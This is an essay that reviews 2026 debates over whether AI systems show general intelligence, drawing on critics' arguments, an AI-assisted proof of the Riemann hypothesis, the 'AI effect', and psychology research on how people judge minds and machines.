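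A sensible conversation can be much stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine, because imitation is a much better rival explanation in the machine's case. Suppose that an intelligent person and an intelligent machine would each hold such a conversation with probability 0.9. A person without any intelligence would almost never manage it, so we might put that probability at 0.01. For a machine without intelligence that has learned from billions of human sentences, we might put it at 0.6. If we start from even odds and apply the same rule in both cases, the conversation makes us 99% sure that the person is intelligent but only 60% sure that the machine is.

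Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment about an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to everything anyone could type. It would converse perfectly, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent, so good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues don't need a guarantee, however, because an inference to the best explanation only makes its conclusion probable. Language models are also not tables of this kind. Gilestro calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text probably came to between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is about thirty times too small to store all that text even on the lower estimate, though it may well have memorised some passages.

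In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) calls it circular to "use the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system". He thinks that because developers trained the models to produce language that looks thoughtful, such language is no evidence of thought.

Testing a machine on what its makers designed it to do is not circular. Engineers test bridges with the lorries they were designed to carry. The problem arises when developers train a model to produce a sign of an ability and then treat that sign as proof of the ability. A model trained to sound sympathetic will do so whether or not it understands the user's trouble. Computer code is different because it either runs or fails, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

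His objection is therefore strongest against the lowest tier of evidence in the *Nature* article. Passing a Turing test means convincing people that one is human, and models learn to produce text like that written by humans. The expert tier provides better evidence, at least where someone can check the answers independently, because imitating how mathematicians write isn't enough to make a proof valid.

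Even good evidence of expert ability might not be evidence of *general* intelligence. General intelligence is a useful explanation in people partly because related skills tend to go together, but The Yale Review describes AI's skills as jagged. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in unfamiliar combinations. If they are right, the best explanation of a model's successes may be that it has many real abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people. In response to *Nature*'s headline question of whether AI already has human-level intelligence, the blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence is itself a tangle of different abilities. The answer may then depend on which abilities are meant.

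### Similar answers from different processes

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they deny that current models show the abilities that general intelligence requires. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort new photographs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not think this shows that pigeons can reason abstractly.

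Their main evidence about AI is a study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote, in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They say the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

Gilestro reads the same study differently. He reports that the models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people, who were not experts, did no better than chance. He objects to calling the models' better performance an illusion of knowledge and the people's worse performance a different method.

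The models were better at identifying unreliable sources, but the difference in confidence matters too, because confidence based on poor evidence eventually leads to a serious mistake. That difference is also one of behaviour, so the study gives a reason to examine how a system behaves when it is unsure, as well as how often it is right. It doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to examine.

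Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say that the term originally referred to flexible, robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that good benchmark scores don't meet this standard. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

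That definition fits badly with their argument about different processes, because it covers only what an agent achieves. A system that could reach its goals in almost any environment would be intelligent under this definition, however it worked inside. The process would matter only as a clue to how the system will behave in untested situations. Gilestro adopts a similar definition and concludes that people who deny that language models have any intelligence now need to provide evidence.

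A difference in process counts against a model's intelligence only if intelligence requires thinking in roughly the way people do. Maudlin says something close to this when he writes that we credit others with intelligence because we think they do what we do in "appropriately similar ways". Experiments comparing people with models can show that their processes differ, but they can't establish this belief about what intelligence is.

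### Feser's different account of intelligence

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues' argument fails regardless of the evidence, because of how it defines intelligence. He says they define it by the tasks it makes possible, which would not distinguish real intelligence from a good imitation. In the same way, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that his find isn't pyrite. Feser regards mathematics, language and science as results of intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

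Feser also denies that the question calls for an inference to the best explanation. Nobody weighs the evidence to decide whether the magicians Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, because we know that sleight of hand can only imitate magic, however impressive the show. He thinks we likewise know that computers can only imitate intelligence because, as Searle also argued, they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. The word "love" usually goes with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the word can produce sensible sentences about love. More training makes the imitation more convincing, but in his view it never gives the machine a grasp of the concept.

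Feser is right that defining intelligence by tasks assumes that doing the tasks is enough. But his comparison with magic also rests on an assumption. We can be sure that sleight of hand isn't magic because we know that magic would involve something like making a coin cease to exist, and that palming a coin doesn't do that. To be equally sure that computers don't grasp concepts, we would have to know that nothing can grasp a concept by operating on physical signals. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of the signals they receive, and no single neuron knows what "love" means.

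Someone who believes that brains produce understanding from such signals therefore needs a reason to think that computers can't. Feser defends his account of intelligence in *Immortal Souls*. Readers who believe that the intellect is more than neural activity won't be troubled by the comparison with brains. For other readers, the analogy with stage magic only restates the claim they doubt.

### Which claims later events overtook

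Several of the factual claims that critics made in early 2026 were fair at the time but are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's solutions to some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote that AI had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. A commenter on Leiter Reports quoted researchers who had used AI on the problems and called the ones it solved "low-hanging fruit". Another commenter saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs. In autumn 2026, however, AI proved conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. Critics can still say that the proofs recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians do a great deal of that too.

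Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models struggle with long tasks. Anthropic's Mythos has since completed about half of the software tasks that take a person 16 hours. They also cited research showing that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the work in a typical occupation. Claude Fable 5.2 now succeeds at 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This weakens their point but does not refute it, because the model still fails at most of the projects and an occupation involves more than separate projects. A commenter on Leiter Reports cited scores of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that AI had far to go, and the best score is now above 70%.

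Their claim that models lack lasting goals of their own has held up better. Chen and colleagues accepted it in February and argued only that intelligence doesn't require such goals.

None of these events affects Vannacci's or Feser's arguments. If token prediction is enough to explain a chatbot's small talk, it is also enough to explain a new mathematical proof, and Feser can regard the proof as a better imitation.

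Gilestro asks critics to name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds, and to accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close, since they ask for reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, but they would still need to say how reliable and how unfamiliar. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version of his letter, Vannacci says the proof he asks for is not impossible in principle, but he doesn't describe an experiment that could provide it. Feser would probably reject the request because he thinks the question is conceptual and no experiment could settle it.

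## Changing the definition of intelligence after a machine succeeds

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence, or as essentially human, once machines have it. Chess is the standard example. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Critics called this brute force, and many people stopped regarding chess as a good test of machine intelligence.

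Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the pattern in her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*. Once a program solves a problem, people stop treating the ability to solve it as evidence of intelligence, which leaves AI researchers with whatever remains unsolved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a slightly different observation in 2002, that people call a system mere computation once they understand how it works. Brooks's version fits Deep Blue well, since anyone can grasp the idea of searching through moves, but it fits language models less well because nobody can yet explain in detail how they find most of their answers.

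After the program AlphaGo defeated the best players of the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. That reaction may be a bias, but critics of the chess computer Deep Blue were right that it could do almost nothing besides play superb chess.

### What people consider essential to being human

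Santoro and Monin investigated the AI effect in a survey and four experiments with 5,111 people in total. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They thought people shared ten of these with AI, including using language and logic, doing computations and recognising faces. They considered the other ten distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, even on doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

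In one experiment, Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. The participants then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the others did. In another experiment, Santoro and Monin simply told participants that AI was improving, and found the same shift.

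Monin calls the increase a "bump". An experiment with about 400 people in each group can usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a reliable shift in the ratings may still be small.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the other participants did. Instead of dropping abilities from the list once machines have them, as in McCorduck's pattern, these participants kept them all and gave more weight to some of the other attributes.

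The experiments also measured beliefs about people, not judgements of AI. Someone can decide that love matters more to being human than they had thought and still believe that a language model reasons well. Participants did not evaluate a test score or say what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, so the results cannot show that people raise the standard for machines after a success. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI.

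### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, an AI system helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except one and themselves. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the estimate and the true count stays small, growing only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming it is true.

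On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He first said that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

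*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been mathematically proven to be unable to accept an incorrect proof.

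*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge also described who contributed what. He and Claude had been combining ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and Alpöge steered them to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument needed a long chain of constructions, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

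Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had projected a solution in 2035, and in July it had projected one in the 2040s.

### Whether the human guidance explains the result

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misinterpreted it. He stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. He adds that the proof relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that fields such as medicine have nothing comparable. He likens the result to Deep Blue's victory, which he considers an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

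Marcus doesn't say in this post how he thinks people find proofs. His description of Lean as symbolic AI reflects his long-standing view that intelligence requires symbols, but his argument about guidance doesn't depend on that view.

Alpöge's letter supports the claim that his guidance mattered. It does not establish that Claude would have failed without him, and a result from the previous month makes a general rule of that kind hard to defend. The result concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem made up of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition mentions at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions at once. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, which is already about a million billion when *n* is 50. Better methods than trying them all had existed for decades, but the Exponential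 Time Hypothesis said that there was a limit:

time needed in the worst case ≥ 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* greater than 0

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. The algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive *c*, the algorithm beats the supposed limit once *n* is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

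An AI system can therefore make a major discovery without an expert steering it. But people had formulated the hypothesis and recognised its importance long before, so the result doesn't show whether a model could have identified such a question itself. It also doesn't show what would have happened on the Riemann hypothesis, which may have been harder.

Anthropic reports that in August, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. According to Anthropic, Sumner's contributions were mostly messages such as "keep going". The model did not prove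 the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound in related mathematics.

Claude failed with a non-mathematician in August and succeeded with an expert in November. Marcus could point to this contrast, but the expert was not the only difference. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, which he and Claude had and the August attempt lacked. The model may also have improved. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the November model the October result without an expert and see how far it got.

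Marcus's argument about AGI is weaker. He writes that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the process. By the same reasoning, Alpöge would lack general intelligence, because he needed Claude. Able people often depend on collaborators, and their contributions are better evidence of their intelligence than whether they could have managed alone.

Marcus's point about checking is the strongest part of his post. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. A model can use Lean to check with certainty whether a proof works, but no program can do the same for a diagnosis or a business plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects almost the same limit. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he expects the methods behind the proof to make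 AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus sees this as a reason to expect limited effects, while Yudkowsky finds it alarming because he thinks improvements to AI can also be tested.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs can be valid but think a mathematical proof should do more. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could share those ideas with other mathematicians. A reader who follows a proof does not have to take the theorem on trust. But most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis today do so because a computer accepted 17 million lines that they will never read.

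The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar complaint in stronger terms, accusing AI companies of putting the "technical validity of logical statements" above clarity and understanding. The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. Few human proofs would meet that standard, since referees overlook mistakes, and the checks on this proof were unusually thorough.

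De Toffoli and Duede give an account of what proofs are for. They assume that people can grasp mathematical ideas, but they do not say what grasping one consists of or whether a machine could do it, so their argument is compatible with any of the three broad views of the mind.

The demand for understanding in De Toffoli and Duede's account of proof is older than language models. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Philosophers and mathematicians argued for years about whether a proof that nobody could read in full was a proof at all. The article's introduction nevertheless calls De Toffoli and Duede's account a "radical new definition" of proof, which makes it look like a clear case of changing the rules after losing. They themselves write that mathematicians have widely regarded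 formal proof as the ideal.

One person cannot always understand the whole of a human proof either. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up thousands of pages across hundreds of articles, and mathematicians accept it although few, if any, have mastered all of it. A defender of the new standard can answer that somebody understood each article. If that is enough, the Riemann proof might eventually meet the standard. Alpöge has already put some of its main ideas into words, and he expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

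The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for a solution in 2000, has to settle a version of this question. On December 4, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported that the institute had not decided and that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". Two days later, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that formal verification alone does not satisfy the rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. If the institute applies a condition it set in 2000, it is not changing its standard in response to the machine's success, even if nobody in 2000 imagined a proof that would meet every other condition.

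None of this settles how much ability it took to find the proof. Suppose a recluse died and left 60,000 unreadable pages, and a computer confirmed that they proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians might reasonably complain that they had learned little from the pages, but few would doubt that the recluse had been very good at mathematics. Even if De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians should want, the result can still be strong evidence about what AI can do.

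### Whether AI has overtaken people in mathematics

By contrast, the mathematician Kit Yates predicts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof will come to be seen as a turning point, when it became clear that AI was better than humans at what may be the hardest kind of thinking people do. He compares the proof to Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. He thinks producing proofs may no longer be the main bottleneck in mathematics.

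Yates ranks mathematics among human activities but does not explain what mathematicians do in their heads. Readers who conclude from his ranking that AI is now more intelligent than people have to assume that the tasks people find hardest require the most intelligence. Almost no one can multiply two twenty-digit numbers without paper, yet a cheap calculator can be built to do it.

His claim about mathematics has better support because it does not depend on one proof. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, each solving a well-known open problem. AI has repeatedly found proofs that the best mathematicians had looked for and missed, so it has overtaken people if that is the standard. The autumn's results are much less conclusive if the standard is doing everything a mathematician does, including deciding what is worth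 proving and explaining it to others.

### When it is reasonable to change the test

A machine's success can reveal something about the machine, the test or both. Suppose that before 1997 someone was 80% sure that world-class chess requires general intelligence and gave a new chess computer a 5% chance of having it. They thought a machine with general intelligence would beat the champion with probability 0.9. A machine without it would win with probability 0.01 if chess requires general intelligence and 0.5 if it doesn't. The computer wins but then fails at other tasks, which a generally intelligent machine would fail with probability 0.1 and any other machine with probability 0.9.

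| | Belief that the machine has general intelligence | Belief that chess requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 5% | 80% |
| After the machine wins | 30% | 30% |
| After it fails at other tasks | 5% | 11% |

The win alone should change both beliefs. Someone who immediately decides that chess was a bad test, and leaves their estimate of the machine at 5%, has ignored part of the evidence. But after the second result, that conclusion is correct. The critics of Deep Blue were right to revise their view of chess because they could explain how the machine had won without general intelligence, and its failure at everything else confirmed their explanation.

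Marcus's comparison between the Riemann proof and Deep Blue is harder to justify on these grounds. The work involved a lot of trial and error, as the 650 failed ideas in August suggest. But a chess program can list every legal move, while nobody can list every idea that might help prove a theorem. Deep Blue was also built only for chess, whereas Claude models write software and answer questions in many subjects. Anyone who thinks the proof required no general ability should be able to name tasks at which the same model will fail for that reason. Marcus suggests some in fields where answers are hard to check, and failures there would support him.

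A revised standard of intelligence should also apply to people. If finding a proof with the help of a collaborator and a large library is no sign of intelligence, then most mathematicians' proofs are no sign of it either. It can be fair to keep a test for people after dropping it for machines, but only if machines can pass it in a way that people cannot. Playing chess well is still some evidence of intelligence in a person, because no person can examine 200 million positions a second, as a chess computer can.

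Naming the test in advance guards against shifting the goal. The former physicist Matt von Hippel did this in 2026, after hearing well-informed people disagree about whether AI would ever do impressive work in physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), he explains that he wanted a problem from his old field that he knew to be hard. He chose one that seemed out of reach because of the amount of computation it required, rather than one that needed a new idea, since nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude met the challenge about a month later.

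Naming a problem in advance also guards against a bias in what companies announce. If a company tries a thousand open problems and publishes the fifty it solves, some of those fifty may have been easy problems that few people had seriously attempted. According to Yudkowsky, this doubt was reasonable for AI's earlier successes but not for the Riemann hypothesis, which he says people had named as a warning sign for three decades. Someone who shared that view beforehand and now calls the proof a curiosity should explain what they have since learned about the problem.

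People can also change the test in AI's favour. For example, someone might say that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would demonstrate great mathematical ability, then say after a machine produces one that it demonstrates AGI.

### When AI's success lowers people's opinion of human thinking

Some people respond to a machine's success by thinking less of the same ability in humans. After the Riemann proof, for instance, someone might conclude that mathematicians had only ever been recombining patterns. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title word for the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. For most of history, only people could hold a conversation, so fluent speech was a good sign of a human mind. Capraro suggests that now that models are fluent too, people may reason in reverse, taking the models' humanlike speech as a sign that humans might think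 like models.

He proposes two ways the belief could spread. The first is *analogical transfer*, in which people notice that two things are alike in one respect and assume they are alike in others. The second is the availability of metaphors. People have described the mind in terms of hydraulics, clockwork and computers, and they can now describe themselves with words such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination".

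LLMorphism differs from the computational theory of mind, since someone can believe that thinking is computation and still doubt that the brain computes anything like a language model does. It also differs from dehumanisation, because a person can hold the belief about everyone, including themselves, without contempt. Capraro accepts that some comparisons are legitimate, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The mistake is to treat these similarities as a complete account of human thought and leave out the body, emotions, childhood development and responsibility to other people.

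The inference Capraro criticises is bad, because a proof by Claude is very weak evidence about how Riemann worked. But his definition is a problem because it counts the belief as biased from the start. Brain studies he cites found that next-word prediction can partly model how the brain responds to language. Someone might conclude from such studies that human language is more like a language model than most people suppose. They may be wrong, but they have not reasoned from fluency alone, and a questionnaire that measured only how strongly people hold the belief could not distinguish them from people who have.

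Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has, but he makes testable predictions. He expects people who hold the belief more strongly to see workers as easier to replace, mistake fluent answers for expertise, and hold others less responsible for their actions. In medicine, they might pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how the patients look. He is unsure whether heavy use of language models makes the belief more likely, since people who know the technology better may also notice more ways it differs from the human mind.

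*AI-induced dehumanization*, by Kim and McGill, reports experimental evidence for a related effect. When a virtual assistant or humanoid robot seemed to have social and emotional abilities, consumers credited it with a more humanlike mind. They still considered it less human than a person, but their judgement of people moved down towards their judgement of the machine, and they were more willing to treat employees badly. Kim and McGill call this "assimilation-induced dehumanization".

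The effect depended on the machine's abilities. When it had abilities no human could have, participants contrasted people with it instead of likening them to it. The effect was also weaker when the machine seemed to have only high cognitive ability, because participants then thought it had less of a mind. If these findings extend to language models, a friendly chatbot is more likely than a system that proves theorems to lower people's opinion of each other.

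This may also explain why Santoro and Monin's participants reacted differently. They read about advances in AI at a time when most people thought love, humour and morality were far beyond it, so those attributes offered an easy contrast. Kim and McGill's participants encountered machines that seemed to have some of those social and emotional qualities. However, Santoro and Monin measured what people consider essential to being human, whereas Kim and McGill measured how people perceive and treat employees. Neither pair asked participants how they think human reasoning works, which is the belief Capraro's account concerns.

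## What ordinary people believe about minds and how they judge AI

A *folk theory of mind* is a person's everyday, mostly untaught beliefs about what minds are and how they work. Most people have never had to choose between the three broad views of the mind, and their answers can change with the question. Someone may say the brain produces every thought and also expect to meet their grandparents after death. Psychologists have studied such beliefs mostly without mentioning AI, and experiments on how people judge AI have mostly not measured what participants believe about human minds.

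### Intuitive dualism

*Intuitive dualism* is the everyday tendency to treat the mind as separate from the body. People tend to say that if a machine made an exact copy of someone's body, the copy would have the original's scars but not their knowledge or beliefs. They also tend to think that a man's thoughts about his wife could continue after his body dies. In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, the psychologist Iris Berent reviews these findings and notes that people outside the West also contrast minds with bodies, and that belief in ghosts and spirits is common across cultures.

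Berent has tested which parts of the mind people find hardest to place in the body. *Davinci the Dualist* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2024) describes a list of 80 traits, half of them thoughts, such as telling right from wrong, and half emotions and actions, such as anger or squatting down. Participants decide whether each trait would show up in a scan of the person's brain. In an earlier experiment, people said yes 66% of the time for emotions and actions and 50% for thoughts. With different wording, the figures were 58% and 34%.

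Doubts about whether scanners can detect thoughts would not fully explain participants' answers. People give similar answers about which traits a copy of the body would keep, and the pattern reverses when they are asked about life after death, where they think thoughts are more likely to survive than emotions or actions. Berent has also found that people expect inborn traits to survive death more often than other traits, so their answers depend partly on what they consider essential to a person.

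Berent thinks dualism comes partly from inborn ways of understanding objects and other people. To test whether a learner could acquire dualism without them, she and Sansiveri put the brain-scan questions to two early OpenAI models. GPT-3 answered yes 63% of the time when asked about emotions and actions, and 54% when asked about thoughts. GPT-3.5 showed a stronger bias. A learner can therefore pick up at least part of the pattern from what people write, though children may not learn it that way.

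Some people show signs of dualism even though they reject it. In the experiments in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, participants sorted words into "body" and "mind", with each category sharing a response with a word such as "solid" or "airy". They found the task easier when "mind" was paired with "airy", even if they said the mind is physical. The association may reflect a hidden belief, but it could also come from familiar metaphors, since people can speak of airy thoughts without believing that thoughts resemble air.

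### Why a single scale is misleading

Researchers used to place people on one scale, with dualism at one end and physicalism, the view that the mind is nothing more than the physical brain, at the other. In *A free will needs a free mind*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2018) found in two studies that the usual questions measure two separate beliefs. A person can score high on both or low on both, so someone who rejects the soul may still doubt that brain processes explain everything about the mind. The two beliefs also related differently to belief in free will. Dualism was associated with a preference for trusting one's experience, and physicalism with a preference for rational analysis.

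*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano, 2025) reports a survey in which participants answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They rated whether each consists of something physical, whether physical parts are necessary and sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. They generally treated digestion as physical, which suggests that they understood the questions, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. Those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul were more likely to consider consciousness non-physical. Metzgar and colleagues conclude that physical and non-physical views of consciousness are both common, so it would be too simple to say that ordinary people are dualists.

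Many people are dualists about only part of the mind. *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain* (Cruz and Mata, 2026) reports that people are more likely to attribute something to the soul if it involves a strong first-person experience. As the title indicates, they tend to attribute love to the soul and mathematics to the brain.

This does not fit easily with Berent's finding that people consider thoughts less bodily than emotions, though Berent asked what a scan would detect, while Cruz and Mata asked about the soul. The two results also suggest different reactions to AI, although neither study asked about machines. If people think of knowledge as the least physical part of the mind, an AI system that passes an expert exam should surprise dualists more than others. If they already see mathematics as something the brain does, dualists could accept that a machine is brilliant at mathematics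 and still insist that it will never love anyone.

### What people expect of a simulated brain

The argument from physics for machine intelligence depends on the premise that an accurate simulation of an intelligent brain would itself be intelligent. In *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater report how ordinary people react to a similar idea. They asked 482 people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and built an android that looked exactly like them and contained a perfect computer simulation of their brain. Another 404 people imagined a molecule-by-molecule copy of their body and brain. Both groups rated 25 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree).

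| The duplicate would... | Android with simulated brain | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| think | 5.05 | 5.21 |
| solve problems | 5.34 | 5.19 |
| be intelligent | 5.36 | 5.13 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| feel pain | 4.25 | 4.88 |

The groups differed reliably on only three of the 25 statements, those about feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights. On average, people mildly agreed that a simulated brain would think, about as strongly as they did for a copy made of flesh. The participants came from more than 100 countries, but they had all clicked on an advertisement for a free personality test, and their average age was 25. Their answers also varied widely, which means many of them disagreed with the average.

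People are much more sceptical that an AI system is conscious when it is not a copy of a person. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with 3,455 people, who imagined future systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose if the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and rose most if a person had gradually turned into the AI while keeping their memories. Ratings of the most advanced systems were also sharply divided, with many very low and many very high.

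Ordinary people therefore seem more willing to see machines as intelligent than as conscious. This is a reason not to use surveys about conscious AI to predict how people will react to an AI's test score.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People often use what they know about human abilities to judge what AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, gave 414 mathematics questions from an international school test to people online to find out how hard each one was. People answered 67% correctly and ChatGPT 82%. But ChatGPT did no worse on the questions people found hard than on the ones they found easy.

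Dreyfuss and Raux then paid other participants for accurate predictions. Of these, 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on particular questions and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. On average, the second group expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was almost exactly its actual score. However, they expected it to do worse on questions that people find harder. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as the predictions for people did, but accurate predictions for ChatGPT would not have fallen. The predictions explained 39% of the variation in people's success from question to question and only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

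The average participant's predictions for ChatGPT nearly matched those that the most optimistic tenth of participants made for people. Participants seemed to imagine ChatGPT as a very good student.

The assumption behind this is similar to the one that testing organisations use to mark school exams. The school test in the experiment relies on a formula that relates a student's chance of answering a question correctly to the student's ability (θ) and the question's difficulty (δ):

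chance of a correct answer = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − δ)))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Suppose that guessing is impossible (*c* = 0) and *a* is 1. A strong student has an ability of 2 and a weak one an ability of 0, while an easy question has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one a difficulty of 2. A teacher who starts with even odds that a new student is strong should reason as follows:

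| | Strong student succeeds | Weak student succeeds | Belief that the student is strong after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 98% | 88% | 53% | 13% |
| Hard question | 50% | 12% | 81% | 36% |

When a student fails an easy question or solves a hard one, the result is strong evidence about the student's ability. Participants adjusted their opinions of ChatGPT in the same way. They lost more confidence in it after seeing it fail an easy question than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard question than an easy one.

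This reasoning fails if the questions that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for the system. Someone who sees a chatbot get a primary-school sum wrong may conclude that it can't do algebra, even though the mistake may reveal little about that. People may also trust a chatbot too readily to add up a shopping bill after seeing it solve an olympiad problem.

Dreyfuss and Raux model a company with an easy task and a hard one. If the company sees AI as a worker with one level of ability, it will use AI for both tasks or neither, even when AI is better at only one of them. Such a company adopts AI too late and then uses it for too much.

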